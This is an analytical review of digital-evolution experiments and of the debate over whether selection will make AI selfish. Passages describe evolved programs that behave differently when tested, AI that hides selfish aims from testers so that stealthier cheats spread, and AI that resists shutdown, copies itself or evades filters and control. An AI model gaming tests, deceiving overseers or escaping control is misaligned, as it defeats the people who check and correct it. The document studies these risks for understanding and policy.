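Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created the Avida system in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they gave extra processor time to programs that performed computational tasks, and researchers could choose the tasks and the rewards.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could copy itself but not perform any logical operations. Copying errors changed, added or removed instructions. The energy that programs needed to run was scarce. Each program received energy in proportion to its length, so short programs had no built-in advantage. Programs received more energy for performing any of nine logical operations. The simplest operations doubled a program's supply, and the hardest,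 which compares two strings of 32 digits and marks where they match, multiplied it by 32. These rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine operations would get energy about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

Of 50 populations, 23 evolved the hardest operation. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the operation first appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before the operation appeared had destroyed a simpler rewarded operation and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation, the hardest operation disappeared.

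No particular simpler operation was necessary for the hardest one to evolve. In 360 further populations, Lenski and colleagues withheld the reward for one or two simpler operations, and 34% still evolved the hardest. But complex operations evolved by building on simpler ones only if selection favoured those too.

In Tierra, a program could leave more copies by using another's code, whereas in Avida it could also gain a great deal by performing logic operations that had no effect on its neighbours. Lenski and colleagues rewarded these operations, so selection made the programs good at logic. Of the 23 mutations that first produced the hardest operation, 20 would have been harmful without the reward for it, because they damaged other abilities or made copying less efficient.

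Avida programs compete for places on a grid, and their location can favour extreme self-sacrifice. *Suicidal selection* (2019) reports that programmed cell death can evolve solely through kin selection, in an experiment where each program's offspring are placed in the eight positions around it.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers began with a self-copying program written by a person. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes an older line of work, starting with Barricelli's simulations of simple interacting elements, in which copiers arise by themselves.

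In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. They repeatedly joined two randomly chosen programs, ran the result and split it back into two. They set no goal, gave no rewards and never added or removed programs. A program could therefore spread only by overwriting others, and the scarce resource was space.

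In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Takeover was about as common without random mutation, because the programs also changed each other. Even when the researchers added one working copier by hand, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. The code on the left-hand side of a pair could destroy a copier on the right before the copier ran.

Whether copiers arose also depended on the programming language. In one language where a single byte could copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In another, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. No copier arose there in billions of executions, although a handwritten one spread quickly.

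Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the same researchers, have since corrected this in *BFF*. They built a detector that recognises a self-copier before it spreads. When programs interacted, as in the original method, finding a self-copier took about 5 million tests on average. It took 29 million with purely random programs, but only 450,000 with random programs in which half the bytes were instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way of finding copiers. Copiers still need interaction to spread, however, because a program cannot replace another without meeting it.

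The original researchers also arranged programs on a grid and ran them with the instruction set of a real microprocessor, the Z80. The first copiers often formed what the researchers called "a sort of symbiotic ecosystems", in which several types coexisted. More robust copiers, which used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, usually replaced them later.

### When programs also had to solve problems

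In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to this approach. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a different formula to calculate. A program that passed a test on its formula had a 100% chance of interacting with another, minus a deduction for the time it took, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Programs that passed still had to copy themselves, whereas a standard evolutionary algorithm would have copied them. Programs that could copy themselves overwrote those that could only calculate.

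Copying and problem-solving evolved together. The first successful copiers used a long chain of repeated instructions that filled all 32 bytes, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Compact copiers, which needed only a few bytes, then replaced them and left room for calculation. Compact copiers also took over when there were no tasks, because they were more likely to keep working after a mutation, but they did so more slowly. When the researchers removed the block-copying instructions, a different compact copier evolved. It replaced the bulky ones reliably only when there were tasks to solve.

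In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently when tested. The deduction for time favoured programs that stopped as soon as they had an answer. One part of the processor held the task's input during tests but always held zero when two programs met. The programs checked that value and stopped early only when it was not zero. Recognising a test earned no reward itself, but it let a program save time during the test and still copy itself at other times.

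Programs on isolated grids solved only the simplest type of formula, and harder types required some contact between grids. When 5% of meetings were with a program drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy formulas could become starting points for harder ones. Evolved copying gave programs no advantage in solving problems. They solved more of the hard tasks when the computer copied them automatically.

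### Stealing among programs

The random-code experiments allow programs to destroy one another but do not measure whether they cooperate. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) added a social dilemma in *Tapes Together Strong*. They started with 16,384 random Z80 programs and gave each 24 units of energy per round. Every instruction used one unit, and a program with more energy than its partner ran faster. An instruction called STEAL took energy from the partner, but 20% of it was lost in the transfer.

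The table gives each program's change in energy if copying takes 11 instructions and a theft removes 16 units.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because stealing brings 12.8 more units whatever the partner does, but two programs that steal each other's energy gain less than two that don't. If these payoffs were fitness, programs that steal would take over a population whose members met at random and had no memory.

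When every program received the same energy, stealing fell to low levels, even with random partners and no memory. Jha and colleagues explain that thieves drained the energy they needed to finish copying themselves. Programs that did not steal built up reserves, which made them faster in later meetings. In one recorded meeting, such a program stopped a thief partway through and overwrote its code.

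Thieves made up about a fifth of the population on average when they received anywhere from 25% to 95% of what they took, so inefficient theft was not the whole explanation. The amount taken made more difference. Thieves' average share of the population ranged from 8% to 31%, but it did not consistently rise or fall as they took more.

Exploitation won under other rules. In a simplified model, each player always cooperated or always defected, and the one with more accumulated energy was more likely to copy itself over the other. If the computer compared their energy after they played, defectors took over, because a defector could immediately use what it had gained to make a copy. If it compared their energy before they played, cooperators took over. Cooperators also won if the copying itself came before play. Each pair then consisted of two cooperators or two defectors by the time they played,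 so assortment was complete even though the partners had met at random.

Stealing also became common in one version of the machine-code experiment. Each theft removed 16 units of energy, the program with more energy always ran first, and programs could give energy away without loss. When the researchers took the energy for each instruction from the program whose memory it used, rather than from the program that ran it, sharing became common instead. But in an experiment without stealing, the same rule led programs to evolve to copy themselves from inside their partner's memory, which used the partner's energy.

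When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations whose programs met random partners collapsed into simple programs with little energy. Populations whose programs met only their neighbours kept more energy and evolved more complex code. Local meetings also helped in a test with two kinds of sums, one solved jointly and one solved alone. Each program earned 6 units of reward if both solved the joint sum and 5 if both worked alone. If one worked alone while the other solved the joint sum, the first earned 7 and the second earned 2. The programs came to favour the joint sum, even though working alone earned a higher reward whatever the partner did.

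Two features of the design limit what these results show about cooperation. Jha and colleagues excluded theft without loss, which they expected would have shifted evolution entirely towards competition. And the programs they call cooperators cooperated only in that they didn't waste their partner's energy. They still reproduced by overwriting others, which is destructive by most other standards.

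### Language models that reproduce through a text

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), the replicator was a text containing what was needed to build and train a small language model that would produce the text again. A larger language model wrote the first text. Errors in a model's output were the mutations. Hintze kept the models separate, so they could not read or change one another.

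Most errors were fatal. In three generations of one lineage, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 all failed to reproduce. Nearly any change broke the text because almost all of it was working code. When Hintze added a passage that the models copied but did not use, a harmless error appeared there. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them, which showed that mutations could be heritable.

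To test the response to selection, Hintze started with a model that copied its text exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each model in a population of 100 got the same amount of computation and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. Accurate copiers therefore left more offspring that worked, and models that needed less computation for training left more offspring in total. Only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce in the first three generations after the start. By generation 16, the average rate of exact copying had risen to 92%, mostly because of two mutations that every surviving lineage carried.

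In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce too. A mutant that barely trained its model was chosen 99 times out of 100 in generation 17. All its offspring were sterile, and the population died out in the next generation.

Content that was not under selection deteriorated. One lineage carried a short story that shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 over 300 generations, losing words and meaning. Another answered 100 factual questions correctly at the start and 84 at the end. In contrast, when Hintze selected a lineage for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, its score rose from about chance to perfect in 107 generations. Part of that lineage's code for varying the block-catching rules still decayed, without affecting the score.

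Hintze also tried passing on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a text. He evolved 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, selecting for the same block-catching task. Average scores rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated, but 12 survived because, in each, an error had disabled the line of code that changed the weights. Offspring were then exact copies, so none had fatal mutations, and this type took over. These populations stopped evolving because they had no variation left. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

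This matters for larger models because copying a model's file is normally exact and so produces no variation. Hintze tested another way of copying, in which a small but real language model taught a new one. The new model learned to reproduce the heritable text almost perfectly, but on standard tests it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Producing a population of 100 better copies would take an estimated four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze concludes that very small models can evolve into narrow specialists with little computing power, but that evolving a population of accurate copies of capable models is not feasible for now.

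### Whether computer viruses evolve

Ordinary computer viruses also copy themselves, and some spread much further than others. Ray wrote in 1991 that viruses and worms could replicate but, "fortunately", not evolve. He argued that random changes to ordinary machine code almost always stop it working. Lenski and colleagues agreed in 2003 that viruses need direct intervention to mutate and evolve. On this view, viruses have inheritance and unequal success but hardly any useful variation except what people supply by writing new versions.

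Selection can still act on those versions. If authors drop code that security software catches and reuse code that gets through, the features that evade detection will leave more descendants. But an author can also add something no earlier virus had, to target a particular victim. In the Price equation, that redesign belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. A virus that destroys files is therefore better evidence of its author's aims than of what replication tends to produce.

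Brittleness is a matter of degree. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues and Cicala and colleagues both evolved copiers in the instruction set of a real processor, although Ray had doubted that the code of real machines could evolve much. Their conditions made this easier, since the programs were at most 32 bytes long and the simulated computer redirected invalid memory addresses to valid ones. Random errors in a typical virus would probably have results closer to Hintze's 17 failed copies.

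Ray kept Tierra on a virtual computer partly because programs that evolved on real machines might be hard to eradicate. Hintze raises a similar concern that someone could select small models for their ability to exploit security weaknesses. Those replicators would evolve, but a person would again have chosen the criterion for success.

### Which behaviours recurred

Random changes supplied variation in every system except the weight-copying populations that stopped mutating. In the random-code experiments, programs also rewrote each other. The systems differed much more in what was scarce and in what one program could do to another.

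| System | What was scarce | What people decided | What a program could do to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Memory and processor time | How to share out time and which programs to remove | Run its code, but not change it |
| Avida | Energy and space | Rewards for logical operations | Take its place on the grid |
| Random code | Space | How programs met | Run it and write over it |
| Random code with tasks | Space and chances to interact | Tasks, and the advantage of passing | Run it and write over it |
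| Random code with stealing | Space and energy | The cost of instructions and the losses from theft | Run it, write over it and take its energy |
| Hintze's text-copying populations | Computing budget and places in the next generation | Size of the budget and who could be a parent | Nothing directly |

Reliable copying came closest to being universal. It improved in Hintze's population, and compact copiers that tolerated mutations replaced fragile ones in random code even without a task. But Ray found that some successful parasites in Tierra copied sloppily. Brevity was less general: it helped when processor time or space was limited, but the programs in Avida tended to grow before they evolved the hardest operation.

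Exploitation also recurred, but only where the rules gave programs access to something worth taking. Tierra's parasites needed code they could run, and its hyper-parasites needed parasites whose processors they could capture. Hintze's models competed for the same places but had no way to exploit one another. Overwriting was universal in the random-code experiments, but it was the only way to reproduce there, so its prevalence reflects the system's design more than what selection favors.

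Cooperation depended on the rules too. In Tierra it appeared among close relatives, and in the experiments with joint sums local meetings strengthened it. Restraint from stealing could evolve with random partners. But in the simplified model it disappeared when the computer compared the players' energy after the meeting instead of before, even though the payoffs in each meeting were the same.

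## Whether human control of copying keeps AI from evolving selfishness

The programs in Tierra copied themselves, but people do nearly all the copying of commercial AI. A company trains a model, customers choose it or a rival's, and engineers reuse what worked in the next version. Selection can act on these models as it acts on the wheat that a farmer resows each year. The traits it favours may depend on whether people choose which variants to copy, as in domestication, or the variants copy themselves and no one chooses among them, as in wild selection.

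In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate, because such drives come from natural selection and machines have not evolved. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), attribute to them the view that evolution is irrelevant to what AI will want.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

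The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argued that machines do evolve. His argument has four premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
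4. The mechanisms that sustain altruism among people may fail between AIs and people.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities. New versions resemble old ones because developers adapt existing models or reuse their designs and training data. Some versions sell better than others, and rival companies imitate the more successful ones.

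To illustrate the effects of competition, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might tell its agents "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. Those agents would have more options and would sometimes do better, which would put pressure on other companies to follow. He thinks competition has already eroded safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. Today's neural networks can do much more, but they have abilities that their developers did not foresee.

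Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at people's expense, intended or not. For example, a system that a business cannot easily switch off will tend to outlast one that it can. But the definition also covers an AI that takes over someone's job by doing exactly what its owner asked. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. A power loom that put weavers out of work would also meet the definition. Selection could easily favour AI that is selfish in this sense without giving it a competitive disposition.

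Hendrycks then considers what might make AIs altruistic. AIs far more capable than people would gain little by trading favours with people. Kin selection would favour AIs that help other AIs, and groups of AIs alone might outcompete groups that include people. AIs might reason their way to morality, but this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs act on them.

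This part of the argument overlooks that people can reward an AI by copying it more, as long as they control the copying. An AI that pleases its users can gain from their choices, since partner choice does not require kinship or equal ability. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He asked for a formal model that assumes people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AIs that please them. The model would also assume that people can tie an AI's rewards to its results and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

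Such a model would need to estimate how much cheating increases an AI's copies and how often people catch cheats before copying them. Suppose an AI that cheats earns its owner more and so leaves 10% more copies than an honest one, unless people catch and discard it. If people catch a share q of cheats before copying them, cheating has a relative fitness of 1.1 × (1 − q), so it spreads only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. If cheating doubles the number of copies, the limit is 50%.

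The result also depends on how many people check. With the 10% advantage, if half of all copying is unchecked, the people who do check must catch at least 18% of cheats to stop cheating from spreading. If they handle less than one eleventh of the copying, it spreads even if their checks are perfect. Competition can therefore favour honest AI or dishonest AI, depending on how much cheating pays and how likely it is to be caught. (Harris has since developed a fuller mathematical theory of AI evolution.)

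### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but think we can infer little from this about what will evolve. They use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. These are the dimensions of a "Darwinian space", with clear cases of natural selection in one region and marginal cases elsewhere. The table applies the main dimensions to AI.

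| Dimension | Clear case of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Usually exact, unless someone changes the system |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes, with some trial and error |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
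| Selection | No one chooses the winners | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Godfrey-Smith also considers how much success depends on an individual's own features. A model may spread because its maker already has many customers, which has little to do with how the model behaves.

A less Darwinian process is not necessarily slower or safer. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations pass freely between lineages. But the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks points out in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. He suggests that an AI system could similarly find and adopt code that helped it spread. Deliberate redesign can also speed up change, since nobody has to wait for a lucky mutation. These differences make animals a poor guide to what AI will become, and AI could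 turn out more or less dangerous than the comparison suggests.

### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI development and natural selection is that people select the AI systems. Dog breeders have often selected for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attacked people have been killed or prevented from breeding. These dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness in the ordinary sense. AI developers likewise choose what to release and what to discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

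They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to argue that selection will act on AI. He then predicts selfishness from the behaviour of wild animals, such as lions that kill other males' cubs. In an appendix, he explains that he ignores the distinction between breeding and selection in the wild because developers under competitive pressure have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. In his view, nearly all commercial AI development therefore already proceeds by natural selection.

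Boudry and Friederich are right that selection does not favour selfishness in general, but people may not select for docility. They stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some breeders have produced vicious dogs and armed forces may want lethal AI. Selecting AI to please people also has dangers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which sides with Boudry and Friederich, argues that people are selecting AI to be submissive and that the main danger is sycophancy. It says that chatbots have encouraged users' unhealthy thinking, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide. Hendrycks had also warned that training could reward AIs for telling people what they want to hear.

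Breeders can select only on what they observe, so an AI that understood how people were testing it might hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that the AI would already need to have selfish aims, so the argument may be circular. They say natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

The argument need not be circular, because selection always works on variants that arose in some other way, and flawed training might produce an AI with selfish aims. Testing could then favour the AIs that hid such aims best. In the example with a 10% advantage, suppose people catch 20% of ordinary cheats but only 5% of a stealthier kind. Ordinary cheats have a fitness of 0.88 and die out, while the stealthier ones have a fitness of 1.045 and spread. In the random-code experiments of Cicala and colleagues,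 some programs evolved to behave differently during tests. But evolutionary theory cannot establish how often training gives AI selfish aims.

### Whether markets count as breeding

Boudry and Friederich grant that competition between companies can produce results none of them wanted, but point out that it has not made every dangerous technology more dangerous. Flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and a disaster can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Some early critics of nuclear power expected that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety, yet nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced.

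Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. Engineers can list the main ways in which a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, but AI has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it might fail. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich answer that more uses will bring more kinds of testing, and that farmers bred crops for millennia without knowing how heredity worked. Some of the resulting potatoes were poisonous, but none of this breeding favoured selfishness.

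Aviation is a reassuring example partly because passengers risk their own lives, can choose another airline and will hear about a crash. If an AI agent makes money for its owner by deceiving other people, the owner may have no reason to replace it, and its victims cannot stop the owner from copying it. The market would favour deception even though a person made every choice. This prediction is the same whether we call the process breeding or natural selection. It depends on what buyers reward and on whether the law makes them pay for harm to others.

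### How people might lose control

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels consider AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They call domestication the "breeder" scenario and wild selection the "ecosystem" scenario. They expect wild selection to produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation, as it did in simple digital organisms.

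Such AI would not need to be more intelligent than people. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the paper gives the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple but has evolved to manipulate its hosts. The paper also argues that an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

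Boudry replied in a short comment in PNAS, in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. The dispute is about how domestication could fail and how bad the results would be.

Müller and colleagues warn that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape human control. They contrast this with most breeding of animals and plants, which has changed traits such as fur colour or milk that do not affect people's control over reproduction. Boudry answers that chess programs now far surpass grandmasters but have not become harder to control.

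However, a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may write code and operate other software, so greater ability gives the agent more ways to evade control. Boudry has a stronger argument when he says that ability does not by itself create a desire to dominate. Developers who select for docility as well as intelligence may increase both, unless making an AI more useful also makes it harder to control.

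A second danger is that many different people may do the selecting. Anyone can modify and copy a model whose developer has released its weights. Boudry compares this to the thousands of medieval breeders of crops and dogs, who produced many varieties because they wanted different things. He thinks a similar variety of aims makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

But even if the original developer selects for docility, later users may select for something else, such as the ability to hold people's attention, evade filters or attack computers. Boudry regards this as breeding by people with bad intentions, like the design of addictive cigarettes. That is fair, but someone who keeps whichever version gets past a filter is still selecting for resistance to control. And users with different aims can still favor the same trait, such as persuasiveness, if it serves most of those aims.

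Attempts to eradicate AI that copies itself could also backfire. Müller and colleagues compare them to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 is resistant, and each round of control removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of resistant ones. If the survivors then multiply at the same rate, resistant copies make up 5% of the population after one round, 71% after two and 99% after three. If control removed only 90% of ordinary copies, resistant ones would make up only 11% after three rounds. More effective control removes more copies at first but also selects more strongly for resistance.

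Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but this may not apply to AI that competes with people for electricity and computers, since it would not necessarily need people as a parasite needs its host. Selection does not prevent extinction either, as the example of the lethal driving allele showed. His better argument is that people would have domesticated AIs to help them, whereas the large animals that prehistoric humans hunted to extinction had no allies as intelligent as the hunters.

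### The exchange of July 2026

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered the objection that they had exaggerated how close wild selection is. Boudry then responded to several of their points in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues began with the precautionary principle. They argue that when some experts think society could collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion and not wait for certainty. Uncertainty can justify precautions, but it is not evidence that wild selection is near. Boudry objects that precautions can also do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may be an exception, but doubts that technical experts on AI are the right people to judge whether machines will have goals like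 those of animals.

They also argued that breeding can go wrong because people will be able to judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is a risk but says all breeders worked this way until recently. The comparison works better for ordinary traits than for rare ones. If a system fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. One bad-tempered dog in a million may be tolerable to a breeder, but a single failure of a powerful AI system could do far more harm.

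Müller and colleagues said that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that it could help AI gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and continue a story in which deception makes sense, much as a model may profess love in a romantic conversation. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but he says a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives.

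This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that deception lowers a model's fitness because developers retrain models that show it. If so, a model that deceives without getting caught avoids that penalty, and its spread depends partly on how well it deceives. He is right that for deception to be Darwinian, deceptive models would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and neither side gives evidence that this has happened.

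Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that some AI systems can already copy themselves without explicit instructions. They say this ability, which they do not attribute to evolution, makes wild selection possible. For selection to act, the copies would also have to differ in heritable ways. Boudry's response does not discuss the evidence of self-copying, although it bears most directly on how near the danger is.

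Boudry also objected to Müller and colleagues' warning of a "Wuhan moment", because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of wild selection, while people have bred AI throughout its existence. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that scientists already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have reduced the risk. Boudry doubts that anyone knew every route, and expects it to be equally hard to foresee how self-copying AI might cause trouble.

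### What selection acts on in machine learning

Boudry also draws on an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score on a task, so it rewards a drive to survive only if that drive improves the score.

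But developers and customers also choose between whole models, as in Cowen's example of people preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. When a company withdraws one model and bases its next on another, the two differ in how much they contribute to later models. Drexler's point therefore applies better to selection within training than to selection between products.

Drexler adds that developers increasingly combine many specialised models, which may work together on a brief task without forming a lasting, unified agent. Such a combination is less likely to behave like an animal protecting itself. But selection does not need a unified individual. Transposable elements spread within genomes although they are only parts of an organism, and a prompt or piece of code could likewise spread between AI systems.

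### What both sides accept

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues think wild selection among capable AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that AIs under such selection might seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents into the wild. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says the 2026 paper calls for complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

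They disagree about how close such selection is. Hendrycks believes competition between companies already amounts to natural selection. Müller and colleagues think current research is moving towards wild selection but has not reached it. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the system adds promising versions to an archive. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people set the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He also doubts that escaped AI would threaten human survival.

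The distinction between breeding and wild selection would be more useful if regulators could tell when a system was moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), propose looking for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways of changing those features.
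- Some versions do better than others, for example on benchmarks, in the market or at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world through tools such as browsers, cloud services or robots.

They would require developers of high-impact agents to record how versions descend from one another, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. These requirements would apply whether or not a system has selfish motives, and whether or not we call a market a breeder. But they would not prevent people from deliberately breeding a harmful AI.

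### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

The debate so far treats people and AI as separate populations, one of which may control the other. Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) raises the possibility that the two could instead combine into one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the merger of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells, and calls the idea speculative.

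This would be more specific than the "major transition" that Müller and colleagues foresee. Some major transitions change how life stores and transmits information, as when DNA took over from RNA. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier paper by Rainey, distinguishes these from transitions that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Brooks thinks AI could eventually cause a major transition, but that the trends so far, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution.

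Rainey describes three routes to a joint individual. In the first, AI persists without reproducing. Companies retrain and update it, and it changes which people and groups succeed. He thinks present language models broadly fit this description, which implies that they are not yet a Darwinian population. Human reproduction might become tied to particular AI systems, for instance if institutions allowed people to have children only in association with them. But unless the partnership itself reproduced, it would not be an evolutionary individual.

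In the second route, self-copying AI lineages, the kind Müller and colleagues want to prevent, enter partnerships with people, as independent species do in symbiosis. In the third, AI becomes part of how people develop, and each generation inherits it from the last. Selection could then act on families or other lineages that combine people and AI. An AI that caused its human partners to have fewer children would also be less likely to be inherited, unless it could spread in some other way.

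## Experiments and models of AI systems under selection

The arguments for and against wild selection among AI systems rest largely on comparisons with dogs, aircraft and viruses. Researchers have recently begun to test these arguments on language models. Their results can be hard to interpret, because an AI agent may deceive or attack for at least three reasons. Selection may have favoured agents that did so, the agent may have learned from experience that doing so benefits it, or its model may be imitating how people in human writing behave in similar situations.

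### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, designed an experiment in which only selection and bias in copying could operate. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each round, they all had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

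Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

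The agents had no memory, received no feedback and had no information about how the market paid them. The model that rewrote the prompts also lacked this information, so nothing in the system could plan for the market.

To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, the average agent lost about 210 units a round in both markets. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

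| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Answers became longer and more accurate in the neutral condition, but neither change was statistically significant. The model may tend to add instructions to work carefully when it rewrites a prompt, so some of the rise to 94% may come from rewriting rather than selection. The final accuracy of 94% was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but final token use was not. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy and token use both ended far below the neutral level, so selection must have overcome any such tendency.

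The evolved prompts included "Double-check your calculations" when mistakes cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" when tokens cost money. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from one of the original 20, which never happened in the neutral condition.

### Why accuracy fell when nobody selected against it

Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens, even though the market did not reward wrong answers, because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, so selection on one also changes the other. Language models usually do long calculations more accurately if they write out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the language model rather than the market.

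The Price equation shows how this works. If each extra token lowers an agent's relative fitness w by an amount b, then

Cov(w, accuracy) = −b × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

Agents that use more tokens are more accurate, so the covariance on the right is positive and the one on the left is negative. Selection therefore lowers accuracy even though accuracy has no effect on an agent's income.

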